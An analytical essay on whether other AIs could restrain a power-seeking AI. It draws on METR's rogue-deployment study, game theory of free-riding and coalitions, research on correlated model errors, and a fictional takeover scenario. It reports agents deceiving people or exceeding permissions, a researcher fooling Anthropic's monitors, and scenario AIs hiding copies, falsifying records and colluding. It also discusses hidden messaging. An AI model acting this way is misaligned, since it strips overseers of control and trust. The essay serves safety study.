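METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. They studied "rogue deployments", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

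METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

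The agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. A coalition that looks for an AI planning to rule could miss an agent that takes extra computing time just to finish its work.

METR also tested the companies' defences by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find it very hard to fool the monitors. This protection would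 weaken if future models could plan a complicated attack without writing it down.

These findings are limited good news for the coalition. Small rogue deployments could start, but the companies could probably find and stop them before they became large, provided somebody had a reason to investigate. The findings are also about models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

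Even a tiny deployment could become dangerous if it grew fast enough. Suppose one starts with 1,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.007 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025, and that power is proportional to compute. With a critical share of one sixth and *D* at four months, it would need almost four years to become strong enough to win. If it could double its ratio every week by breaking into poorly protected machines, it would need less than 12 weeks. Growth that fast would be hard to sustain and hard to hide, but the companies would have little time to agree on a response.

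Monitoring by other AIs could shorten the delay. In separate experiments, METR (2026) gave agents a hidden task alongside their official one and asked another model to spot the hidden task. The monitor's success rate depended on its strength relative to the agent's. If the power-seeker is the strongest AI, all its monitors will be weaker, and they may need better access to compensate, such as being able to read its written reasoning.

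Woodside and Hendrycks also suggested that AIs representing different ethical views could form a "moral parliament", which might restrain rogue agents faster than humans could. Humans could let the parliament take reversible steps immediately, such as suspending an account, but decide themselves whether to shut down a data centre.

Faster decisions may help less than better detection. In the first example, the coalition has 13 months. If its response takes four, it has nine months to notice the power-seeker. With a 10 percent chance of noticing each month, it would fail to notice in time in about 39 percent of cases. Cutting the response to one month would lower that to 28 percent, while keeping the four-month response and raising the monthly chance of detection to 20 percent would lower it to 13 percent. If *D* were one month and the response still took four, the coalition would be too late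 even if it noticed the power-seeker on the first day.

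## Whether the other AIs would take the trouble to act

An AI that doesn't want a power-seeker to win may still do nothing to stop it. Joining a coalition uses computing time, interrupts paid work and may provoke an attack, while everyone who wanted the power-seeker stopped shares the benefit. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit without helping to provide it. In the inequality, free-riding lowers the joining share *j*.

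### When one AI's choice matters

Suppose a power-seeker has 10 percent of all power, ten other AIs have 9 percent each, the pooling efficiency *e* is 0.6, and the stopping ratio *d* is 3. The coalition then needs 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, and each member contributes 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. Five members supply 0.27 and six supply 0.324, so at least six of the ten must join.

Now take one of the ten, and suppose that each of the other nine joins with probability one half, independently of the rest. This AI's choice changes the outcome only if exactly five of the nine join. There are 126 ways to choose five out of nine, and 512 equally likely combinations in all, so its choice is decisive 126/512, or 24.6 percent, of the time. If success is worth *v* to the AI and joining costs it *k*, a self-interested AI joins only if

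0.246 · *v* > *k*

Success therefore has to be worth more than four times the cost.

An AI that expects the others to act has more reason to free-ride. If each of them joins with a probability of 90 percent, the AI's choice is decisive only 0.7 percent of the time, when exactly five others join. Success must then be worth about 134 times what the AI gives up by joining. An AI that expects little help also has less reason to act. If each of the others joins with a probability of 20 percent, its choice is decisive 1.7 percent of the time, because usually too few others join for it to make a difference.

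The same ten AIs could settle into all standing aside or into six of them acting. If all stand aside, none gains by acting alone. But if six have agreed to act and know that the other four won't, each of the six knows the effort will fail without it, so it joins as long as success is worth more to it than the trouble of acting. An agreement about which AIs will act can therefore matter as much as how strongly they want to succeed.

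An AI that expects a victorious power-seeker to destroy it may value stopping the power-seeker thousands of times more than what it gives up by acting, so free-riding would be a small problem. But developers also try to train AIs to accept being shut down, a sensible precaution that removes a selfish reason to resist a takeover. An AI trained this way would need another motive, such as concern for the people it works for.

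The calculation also treats the ten choices as independent. If all ten AIs run the same model, they will probably reach the same decision, so none can expect the other nine to join while it stays out. Copies might therefore find it easier to act together, but one shared error of judgement could also stop all ten from acting.

### How states have responded to rising powers

States face a similar choice when one of them grows much stronger than the rest. They can balance against it by arming themselves or forming alliances, pass the buck by leaving that work to others, or bandwagon by joining the stronger side.

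Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of the balance of power, expected states to balance, writing that an excessive accumulation of power "elicits the opposition of others" (quoted in Schweller, 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*). Stephen Walt (1985) gave a reason for this in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*. A state that allies with the dominant power has to trust in that power's continued goodwill, so it is safer to join states that can't easily dominate their allies. By the same logic, an AI with 9 percent of all power should prefer allying with nine AIs of its own size to allying with one that could dominate it.

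Walt later argued in *The origins of alliances* that states respond to threats and not simply to power. He based this on a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. A neighbour that seems hostile can alarm a state more than a stronger country far away. A power-seeking AI could take advantage of this by appearing friendly. If it held 15 percent of all power and ran hospitals well, it might meet less resistance than an openly hostile AI with 5 percent.

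Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, applied the theory beyond modern Europe, where it originated. Three of them edited a companion book of eight case studies, including ancient Assyria, the rise of Rome, China's warring states and the Americas before and after Columbus. That book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", although the theory predicts that balancing will keep any one state from dominating.

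That is a reason to doubt that a coalition would form by itself. The cases do not show that resistance was useless, because a state can balance against a stronger one and still lose. The editors also count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered some strong neighbours. But a coalition meant to protect people from a power-seeking AI would have failed long before the AI controlled most of the world.

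The book discusses several reasons why states fail to unite, and most have a counterpart among AIs. States far from the danger tend to leave the work to those nearby. Among AIs, the nearby ones are those whose networks the power-seeker is already attacking, and the rest may see no urgent reason to help. Medium-strength states may hedge, cooperating with the rising power while encouraging others to oppose it. Domestic groups may resist costly reforms that would strengthen their state, much as a company's sales staff might resist moving chips from serving customers to security work.

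States may also disagree about which rival is the threat. If several want to dominate, weakening one can help another do so. An AI company warned about a competitor's model could suspect that the company sending the warning wants to damage the competitor, and might wait for better evidence. Shirkey and Savic (2017) treat uncertainty and the value of delay as central to decisions about balancing.

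However, waiting can make the power-seeker harder or impossible to restrain. In the example with ten AIs, six are enough to restrain it while it has 10 percent of all power. Once the ratio of its power to everyone else's has grown by about 40 percent, the coalition needs eight. When the ratio has doubled, the power-seeker has 18 percent of all power and would win even if all ten joined.

Kaufman and colleagues also discuss how easily a conqueror can turn its gains into further strength. Ancient empires had to govern conquered land before they could draw soldiers or taxes from it. An AI that captures a data centre may be able to run copies of itself there the same day, leaving others less time to react. But new states have sometimes entered a system and restored the balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. New AI developers could do the same, but they would need chips, which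 take time to get.

Resistance may also weaken once a power is far enough ahead. In a book reviewed by Stuenkel (2015), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue this about the United States after the Cold War, claiming that above a certain concentration of power, other states' attempts at balancing largely stop constraining the leader. If AIs behave similarly, *j* falls as the power-seeker's share *s* rises, and the critical share calculated with a fixed *j* is too optimistic. Suppose *e* is 0.6, *d* is 1.5 and 80 percent of the others are willing to join. A power-seeker with a 20 percent share then loses, because the coalition has 0.384 and needs 0.30. If the power-seeker's size deters half of those who would have joined, the coalition has only 0.192, and the power-seeker wins.

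Daniel Nexon, a political scientist who reviewed four books on the balance of power, wrote in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence in those books contradicted the stronger versions of the theory. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, he wrote that a weaker version might be salvageable. History therefore gives some reason to expect opposition to a power-seeking AI, but little reason to expect enough of it in time. AIs could do better than ancient kingdoms because they can exchange evidence within seconds and don't have to move armies. But many AIs have no territory or independence of their own to defend, so they could also do worse.

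### Why the weaker members may not trust one another

AIs that want to resist may still hesitate if a partner could turn on them after they win. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies this problem in politics where nobody can make binding promises. In their model, a group can take control if it holds more than half of the power, but it lasts only if no smaller group inside it could throw out the others and then stay together.

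If four AIs have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker ones can remove the strongest because their combined power is 12. Any two of the remaining three could then remove the third, but afterwards the stronger of the two would remove the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to join in, so the three stay together.

Now suppose the powers are 3, 4, 8 and 10. The three weaker AIs together have 15, a larger majority than before. But once they had won, the AI with 8 could remove the other two, which have only 7 between them. Those two can't trust it, so they don't join the coalition, and the strongest AI survives.

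The strongest AI doesn't rule alone, but it can form a stable group with the AI that has a power of 8 and one of the two weakest, because no member of that group is stronger than the other two combined. If members divide the gains in proportion to their power, the two stronger AIs prefer the partner with 3 to the one with 4, because it takes a smaller share, so the AI with 4 is left out. In both examples, the other AIs together have more power than the strongest AI, and the margin is wider in the example where the strongest AI survives.

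The AI with 8 could make itself trustworthy by giving one unit of power to the AI with 4, provided that it can't take the unit back. The powers would then be 3, 5, 7 and 10. The first three have 15 in total, and none of them is stronger than the other two combined, so they can remove the strongest and stay together. The AI that gave up a unit would be better off despite being weaker, because it would get 7/15 of the gains, or 47 percent, compared with 8/21, or 38 percent, in the group with the strongest.

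Nearly equal power doesn't guarantee trust either. In a group of four near-equals, three can expel the fourth and remain stable. Three can also expel the rest of a group of five or six. A group of seven is stable, because three members no longer hold a majority and a group of four, five or six would itself be unstable. If ten nearly equal AIs had defeated a power-seeker, seven of them could then expel the other three. Those three might stay out of the coalition from the start if they could guess that they would be the ones expelled.

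Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out much of what restrains real companies. A firm that helps a rival stop a dangerous AI doesn't normally expect the rival to seize its data centres afterwards, because courts and police would intervene. The model better fits relations between hostile governments, or a crisis in which the power-seeker has already disabled the institutions that enforce agreements. It also assumes that every member wants as much as it can get. AIs that care about one another's interests, or about humans, would have less to fear from a strong partner if they could show that they care.

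### Whether one dangerous AI unsettles the rest

Too many AIs may stand aside, but fear could also make AIs attack too readily. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) conjectured that if even one of several advanced AIs would lose nothing by seizing power, the whole group could become unstable, because that AI's move would force others to react and might set off an arms race. Peace would then require every advanced AI to expect a loss from trying to seize power.

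He offers no proof of this conjecture, which extends a simpler model with one AI and one human authority. In that model, the AI can either cooperate and risk being shut down, or take over and lose some reward in doing so. In one example, the AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step. Cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI, and taking over is worth about 99 minus the loss, so the AI gains by taking over if the loss is below 48.75 steps. Humans who know this have reason to shut the AI down first, and the AI has reason to act before they do.

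The model assumes that every takeover succeeds, but the purpose of a coalition is to make takeovers fail. If attempting a takeover means giving up one step of reward and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the AI would try only if its chance of success were above about 52 percent. Other AIs that reliably kept the chance at 30 percent would deter it without changing its goals. Saklakov allows for this when he writes that strong institutional controls could also remove the incentive. An AI's incentive to seize power therefore depends partly on the other AIs, and one AI with bad goals would not necessarily destabilise a well-organised group.

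The conjecture is more plausible for a badly organised coalition. If the AIs can't tell which of them is dangerous, each may arm itself as a precaution, and the others may take this as a sign of hostility. But the ten AIs in the free-riding example could instead all stand aside and let the power-seeker win. Nobody has shown which reaction to expect from AIs.

### Ways to get more AIs to join

Developers could train AIs to count benefits to others. Suppose success is worth twice as much to each of the ten AIs as what it loses by joining. A self-interested AI whose joining decides the outcome 24.6 percent of the time expects to gain only about half of what it loses, so it does not join. An AI that gives equal weight to all ten values success at 20 times its own loss, expects to gain nearly five times that loss, and joins. It would join even more readily if it also counted the benefit to humans.

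AIs that are willing to act do harm if they have poor judgement. Suppose there is one power-seeker among 1,000 AIs, and a monitor flags 99 percent of power-seekers and 1 percent of innocent systems. It will probably flag the power-seeker along with about ten innocent systems. AIs that attacked every flagged system would harm far more innocent systems than guilty ones, so cooperative AIs have to demand further evidence before they act.

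An AI trained to avoid power might refuse the extra access it needs to help restrain another AI. Woodside and Hendrycks suggested that before an agent starts a task, other models could predict what kinds of power it will need and how much. The same method could set a limit for each member of a coalition, such as read-only access to one company's network for two days. Woodside and Hendrycks also noted that power-averse models could be less valuable, especially in war. A firm or army might therefore remove the training that makes its AIs avoid power, and the AIs left to join a coalition would be weaker.

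A regulator could instead fine companies whose AIs stand aside. If success is again worth twice the cost of joining, a fine of just over half that cost would persuade the self-interested AI in the example, provided the fine was sure to be collected. But nobody will collect it if the power-seeker wins. When this AI stays out, the coalition succeeds only if at least six of the other nine join, which happens 25 percent of the time. The fine therefore has to be just over twice the cost of joining to persuade it. Fines deter AIs least from standing aside when the coalition looks likely to lose, which is also when it most needs members.

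If coalition members have to punish bystanders themselves by cutting them off, each may leave that to the others too. A government that can already fine companies avoids this problem, at least within its own borders, but it would still have to distinguish a company that ignored a warning from one that never understood it.

Reputation could partly replace official penalties. Members could share security warnings and spare chips only with companies that helped in earlier incidents. Suppose the burden of helping is 1 unit and a bad reputation does 0.1 units of harm a month. A model that its developer will replace in four months would lose only 0.4 units by refusing to help, which is less than the burden of helping, but a company that plans to stay in business for three years would lose 3.6. Records should therefore be kept on companies rather than on models, which are replaced sooner. Members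 could build up these records during small incidents, before a large one occurs. In the final contest, though, a company that expects the power-seeker to win would have little reason to protect its reputation with the other members.

Binding commitments address both free-riding and mistrust, because an AI that can't break its promise to act can't free-ride, and the others don't need to trust it. Software can make a kind of binding promise that people can't. Suppose two programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to join. Each is written to join if the other's code is identical to its own, and to stay out otherwise. If one owner secretly rewrites a program so that it stays out, the other program detects the difference and stays out too. Neither can exploit the other, and if both owners prefer joint action to no action, neither gains by changing the code. Game theorists call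 this a program equilibrium.

With ten AIs, the instruction could be to join only if at least six programs contain it. If exactly six do, removing it from any one of them would stop the coalition. If all ten do, any one owner can remove it without affecting the result, so owners again have a reason to free-ride. Requiring all ten would prevent this, but then a single refusal would stop the coalition.

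Reading code is also much less useful when the program is a modern AI model, because most of its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that people can't interpret well. Two copies of a model can check that their numbers match, but two different models can't verify each other with such a simple comparison. Even a match doesn't show what instructions an owner has added elsewhere. Saklakov cites results showing that even in simplified settings, working out an agent's best strategy can take more computation than is feasible. A member would also need proof that the code it had read was the code actually running.

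Members could commit resources without understanding one another's AIs. Each could place some of its chips under the control of a short, ordinary program that makes them available to the coalition when six members sign a request. People can check such a program line by line. The AI with 8 in the earlier example could give up its unit of power this way. The signatures would become an obvious target, since a power-seeker that stole six could direct the chips against its opponents.

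A standing body with a duty to act, like Hendrycks's AI Leviathan, could decide in advance which members respond. If a response needs six AIs and the body assigns exactly six, each with a 95 percent chance of acting, all six will act only about 74 percent of the time. If it assigns eight, at least six will act more than 99 percent of the time. But each of the eight is then decisive only 4 percent of the time, which brings back the temptation to free-ride. Self-interest will no longer be enough, so the members will need an enforceable duty or a built-in willingness to act.

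The body could also have its own forces. If it kept 90 percent of its members' power when they acted together, it would need a third of all power to stop the power-seeker in the example, which is 37 percent of what the ten AIs have. Few companies would leave that many chips idle, so the body would probably have to call them up in an emergency. A permanent force of that size would also be more than three times as powerful as the AI it was meant to stop, and people would have to restrain it too.

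Such a body has old precedents. Kaufman and colleagues discuss Daniel Deudney's argument that small ancient republics could protect themselves by forming stable confederations, which he calls co-binding. They add that republics that kept their independence inside a confederation still had reasons to leave the work to others. A standing body of AI companies would have the same weakness unless its members gave up the right to refuse.

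### Whether AIs may act without permission

Many of the AIs needed for a coalition work for rival companies or governments and may have no authority to join. A well-behaved AI that notices an attack on a competitor will normally report it and wait. Most developers would want this, because an AI that breaks into other people's systems whenever it thinks the cause is good enough is exceeding its authority. In the United States, the owner of a hacked computer generally has no legal right to hack the attacker's machines in return. The share of AIs that join would then depend mainly on company managers and public officials, so the history of states becomes more relevant than the AIs' motives.

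The AIs' refusals may not be independent. If five of the ten AIs in the example answer to the same government and it withholds permission, the other five can't stop the power-seeker, however willing they are. That government might suspect a trick, or hope that the power-seeker will weaken the government's rivals first. The company that built the power-seeker may also deny that anything is wrong, since it could lose customers and face lawsuits if it admitted the problem.

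Some useful actions need no special permission. An AI can refuse to carry out the power-seeker's requests, warn its own operators and protect the systems it already manages. If the power-seeker depends on other AIs for chips, money or information, widespread refusal could slow it down considerably. Refusal won't remove copies of the power-seeker already running on captured machines.

For stronger measures, companies and governments could give permission in advance. They might agree that once two independent monitors confirm an attack, members' AIs may, for 24 hours, share the relevant logs and take reversible steps like those suggested for the moral parliament. A short limit reduces the damage from a false alarm, but the power-seeker could wait for the permission to expire if the officials who have to renew it are slow or disagree.

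## Whether the other AIs would side with the power-seeking one

An AI that joins the power-seeker hurts the coalition more than one that stays neutral, because it adds its power to the power-seeker's. Suppose the power-seeker has 10 percent of all power, AIs holding half of the other 90 percent join the coalition, *e* is 0.6 and *d* is 1. The coalition can use 0.5 × 0.6 × 90 = 27 percent of all power and needs 10, so it wins. If neutral AIs holding 18 percent of all power then join the power-seeker, its share rises to 28 percent and the coalition loses.

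In this example, the AIs that change sides would otherwise have stood aside, so the coalition keeps all its members. If members change sides instead, the coalition loses once those members hold about 12 percent of the remaining power. If members with a fifth of the remaining power only stopped helping, the coalition would still win by 16 to 10.

To win, the power-seeker also has to work well with its new allies. If they, like the coalition's members, keep only 60 percent of their power when working together, they add 11 points instead of 18, and the coalition wins 27 to 21.

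An AI might change sides because it wants the same thing as the power-seeker, or because the power-seeker offers it a share of the gains. Copies of one model and models trained in similar ways are the most likely to share goals. AIs with quite different goals could still make a deal.

### Many products built on a few models

Imagine 300 companies that each sell an equally powerful AI product. The products run on three base models, which are large general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular uses, with 100 products on each. Suppose each base model independently has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it seek power.

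If the 300 companies had each built their own model with the same chance of the flaw, about 30 products would have it, and the coalition would almost certainly win. With three base models, there is a 27 percent chance that at least 100 products have the flaw. Those products would hold at least a third of all power, well above the critical share of 23 percent for these values of *j*, *e* and *d*. The expected number of flawed products is 30 in both cases, but with three base models the flaw affects 100 products at a time. The number of independent systems therefore matters more than the number of products or instances.

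The example assumes that all flawed products work together, but whether they would depends on what they want. Copies that all want their developer to own the whole economy are natural allies, while copies that each want control for themselves are rivals, even though they have the same character. Companies also adapt base models with their own instructions and further training, which might remove the flaw from some products.

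If copies of an AI want the same outcome, they may be able to coordinate without sending messages that a monitor could intercept, because each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself.

### How alike different developers' models are

Using models from several developers gives less protection if those models tend to fail together. Most measurements of this tendency compare wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

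Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Outsiders may therefore not know which models are independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews if the rankings were unrelated, but about 20 percent got none with the real models. A coalition that relies on many monitors could have the same problem. Twenty independent monitors that each catch a quarter of attacks would together miss 0.3 percent of them, but if the monitors were as similar as these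 models, they might miss about 20 percent.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. It also found that AI graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. An AI monitor might likewise be too lenient towards a power-seeking AI whose mistakes resemble its own.

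Forecasts show an even closer match. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

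*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The three models count as about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 independent people. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise their total above 1.3. But the range of correlations for people comes from earlier research that may have used different questions, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026.

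Some of this similarity may come from how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is right half the time overall, so from their totals alone we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 50 percent of questions. The actual figure would be 82 percent, because both usually get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

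Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data, allowing for question difficulty. The apparent similarity between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and their similarity appeared only as models from other companies were added. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models on that leaderboard were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect their similarity.

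The reason monitors fail together makes little difference to the coalition, because an attack they all miss still succeeds, even if they missed it only because it was hard to spot. The reason matters more for judging whether AIs share goals, because failing on the same hard questions is not evidence of shared goals. For example, two models can get the same date wrong without either of them seeking power. None of these four studies measured goals.

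Still, similar data and training methods could produce similar goals as well as similar mistakes, and developers increasingly use one model's output to train another. In the example with three base models, suppose a shared training practice has a 5 percent chance of giving all three the flaw, while each model's overall chance stays at 10 percent. The chance that all three have it rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, and if they do, no sound AIs are left to form a coalition.

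### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

Collusion is secret cooperation among some AIs at the expense of humans or other AIs. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, disputes the view that several superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude and act as one. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely and deal with one another repeatedly, especially if their plot would work even if a few AIs refused to join. People can make collusion harder by creating the opposite conditions, such as by using many different AIs and limiting their communication.

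For example, people could ask several AIs to propose designs for a vaccine factory and ask others, with different training, to look for faults. Each AI would see only its own task and remember nothing afterwards. A dangerous design would get through only if every critic that noticed the danger kept quiet. If ten critics noticed it and each had a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others, all ten would keep quiet about 35 percent of the time. If they were copies that always made the same choice, all ten would keep quiet 90 percent of the time.

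Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that it was arrogant to think people could stop twenty AIs much cleverer than themselves from cooperating if all twenty would benefit. Each AI could estimate how the others would reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People would be left out because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough to take part. If people could predict it that well, he argued, they wouldn't need to set AIs against one another, because they could make a deal with a single AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

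Yudkowsky granted that weaker AIs might not cooperate with one another, but asked how they could prevent a catastrophe when stronger AIs arrived six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker AIs could help people plan, test and build defences in advance, leaving fewer resources for a hostile AI to take. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in making AIs search for one another's deceptions, because this would give them reason to think about deception. He considered it less dangerous to build an AI that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about minds.

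Drexler has the stronger argument when people design the whole system. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But AIs that belong to rival companies, keep memories and use the internet are much further from meeting his conditions, and nobody decides which of them may communicate.

His conditions would also hinder a coalition, because ten AIs that can't exchange messages will find it harder to warn one another as well as to plot. The coalition can still send its warnings through human staff, which plotters can't do with their messages. Communication that humans can read therefore helps the coalition more than it helps a conspiracy.

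### Deals between AIs with different goals

Some people take comfort in the thought that AIs whose goals conflict with ours would probably have goals that conflict with one another's too. Two AIs that each want most of the world's resources can't both get them. AIs that care at least partly about humans would share that goal, so they might form a more stable group than AIs with no goals in common.

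AIs don't need a common goal to gain from a deal. Suppose two AIs each value controlling all resources at 100, controlling half at 50 and being shut down at 0. Each expects to get 5 by continuing to work for humans. If they have a 40 percent chance of taking over together, would split the resources equally and would be shut down if they failed, each expects 20 from the attempt. Each would rather win alone, but the deal is worth four times as much as continuing to work. They couldn't bargain if any gain for one were an equal loss for the other, but that is unlikely here, since both lose if humans shut them down.

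Making sure that both sides keep such a deal is harder. A stronger power-seeker could remove its partner once they had won, so an AI that joins one has the same reason for mistrust as the weaker members in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

The AIs could each keep control of something the other needs, or inspect each other's code, if they can interpret it better than people can. They could also build a new AI with a mixture of their goals and hand it their resources. This would require them to solve an alignment problem of their own, since each would need to be sure that the new AI had the agreed goals. If only the AIs could do this, humans could not safely join the deal, because they couldn't check what they were agreeing to.

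Speed would also put humans at a disadvantage. Two AIs could exchange thousands of proposals while a human committee prepared one reply, and each round would give them another chance to protect their own interests. They might also hide messages in ordinary text or code, where only another capable AI would notice them.

### A treaty between rival AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario about such deals. It changes the story of *AI 2027* by giving the leading American company two rivals only a month behind. The company's AI, Agent-4, wants power and expects its developers to discover this, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese AI, which also has goals of its own, studies the copy and decides to cooperate with it. Hundreds of thousands of instances of the two work together throughout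 the Chinese company. The arrangement holds because neither AI can seize power without the other.

The American government shuts Agent-4 down, but the AI has already hidden copies of itself elsewhere. It then publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains control of many of their weapons. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, still put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and they expect to fall behind because the United States has more compute. So they offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to humans.

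Deep-2 would get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts it. The other two AIs tell their governments only about a treaty to limit AI development. To enforce both agreements, the three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. Producing chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90 percent of AI compute and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips.

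Elara-3 and the United States would probably have won a war, yet they settle for a quarter of space. Elara-3 never changes sides, but it negotiates because it wants to avoid mass destruction. The power-seekers are willing to risk that destruction, so they get more than their strength would justify. A coalition can therefore be stronger than its opponents and still give up most of what it was trying to protect.

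The scenario is useful for finding weak points, but it is not evidence that AIs will behave this way. Kokotajlo, who helped choose its events, commented that they felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The author thought it just as plausible that the treaty would collapse and a world war would follow. He had borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he wasn't sure whether the two endings were similar because the situation tends to lead to such a deal or because he hadn't thought of another way out.

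### Rewarding AIs that report others

Humans can make offers too. In the earlier example, each of the two AIs expects 20 from a joint takeover. Suppose humans promise 12 percent of all resources to an AI that exposes such a plot, and the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance they will keep the promise. Reporting is worth 10.8 to it, so it joins the plot. Humans would have to promise more than 22 percent to change its mind.

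Humans could offer less if the AI cared less about each additional unit of resources. If it valued resources by their square root, the takeover would be worth 0.4 × √50, or about 2.8, and reporting would be worth 0.9 × √12, or about 3.1, so it would report the plot. An AI with modest wants might settle for a sum of money. Mistrust among the plotters also reduces what humans need to offer. If an AI that values every unit equally thinks its partner may report first, and this lowers the chance of success from 40 to 20 percent, the takeover is worth 10 to it and reporting is worth 10.8, so it accepts the offer of 12 percent.

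Humans have some advantages over a power-seeking AI in making such promises. They have contracts and courts, whereas an AI that joins a plot has to trust a partner that is already deceiving others. A few people with money could make a small offer without waiting for everyone else to agree. But an AI can't normally sue someone who breaks a promise to it, and only governments could credibly offer a large share of future resources. People may also fail to make any offer until it is too late.

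If an AI reported a power-seeking AI, humans would also have to recognise that the report was true. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. Rewarding AIs for accusations alone would encourage them to accuse their rivals falsely. It would be safer to reward information that people can check, such as the location of a hidden copy. Plotting AIs that expected this would try to leave little evidence, but that would rule out some of their plans.

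### Teaching cooperation without collusion

Training AIs to cooperate better could also make them better at colluding. Woodside and Hendrycks mentioned the objection that the two skills are too closely linked for research on cooperation to be worthwhile. They called the danger "collusion externalities" and argued that researchers could avoid it by choosing carefully what to teach. Unlike collusion, which takes place within a particular group and often depends on secrecy and lies, cooperation is useful in a large group that others can easily join and often benefits from openness and honesty.

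They give a willingness to help strangers as an example of a trait that supports cooperation without helping collusion. They also expect honesty training to discourage collusion, since an AI that answers people's questions about its plans truthfully is a poor partner in a conspiracy. This argument is conceptual, and they reported no experiment testing it.

Cooperative skills are harder to limit to good uses than cooperative dispositions are. An AI that learns to predict its partners, make credible promises and divide gains fairly can use those abilities in a rescue operation or a plot. Some friendly dispositions are risky too. An AI that always returns favours may help a power-seeking AI that once helped it, and an AI that readily helps strangers may help a power-seeking AI that lies about why it needs more chips.

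Secrecy and closed membership are also imperfect signs of collusion. Companies that find a serious software flaw often keep it secret until they have fixed it, and a coalition would have to hide its plans from the power-seeker. It matters more whether the responsible humans can see what the AIs are doing and whether the people affected would object. A coalition could keep its messages from outsiders while giving several independent human inspectors full access.

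Developers could build on this in training by placing AIs in groups where some plans help everyone and others benefit the members at an outsider's expense. They would reward the helpful plans, penalise the harmful ones and reward any AI that told a human about a harmful proposal. The outsider should sometimes be a human and sometimes an AI, so that the AIs don't learn to favour other AIs.

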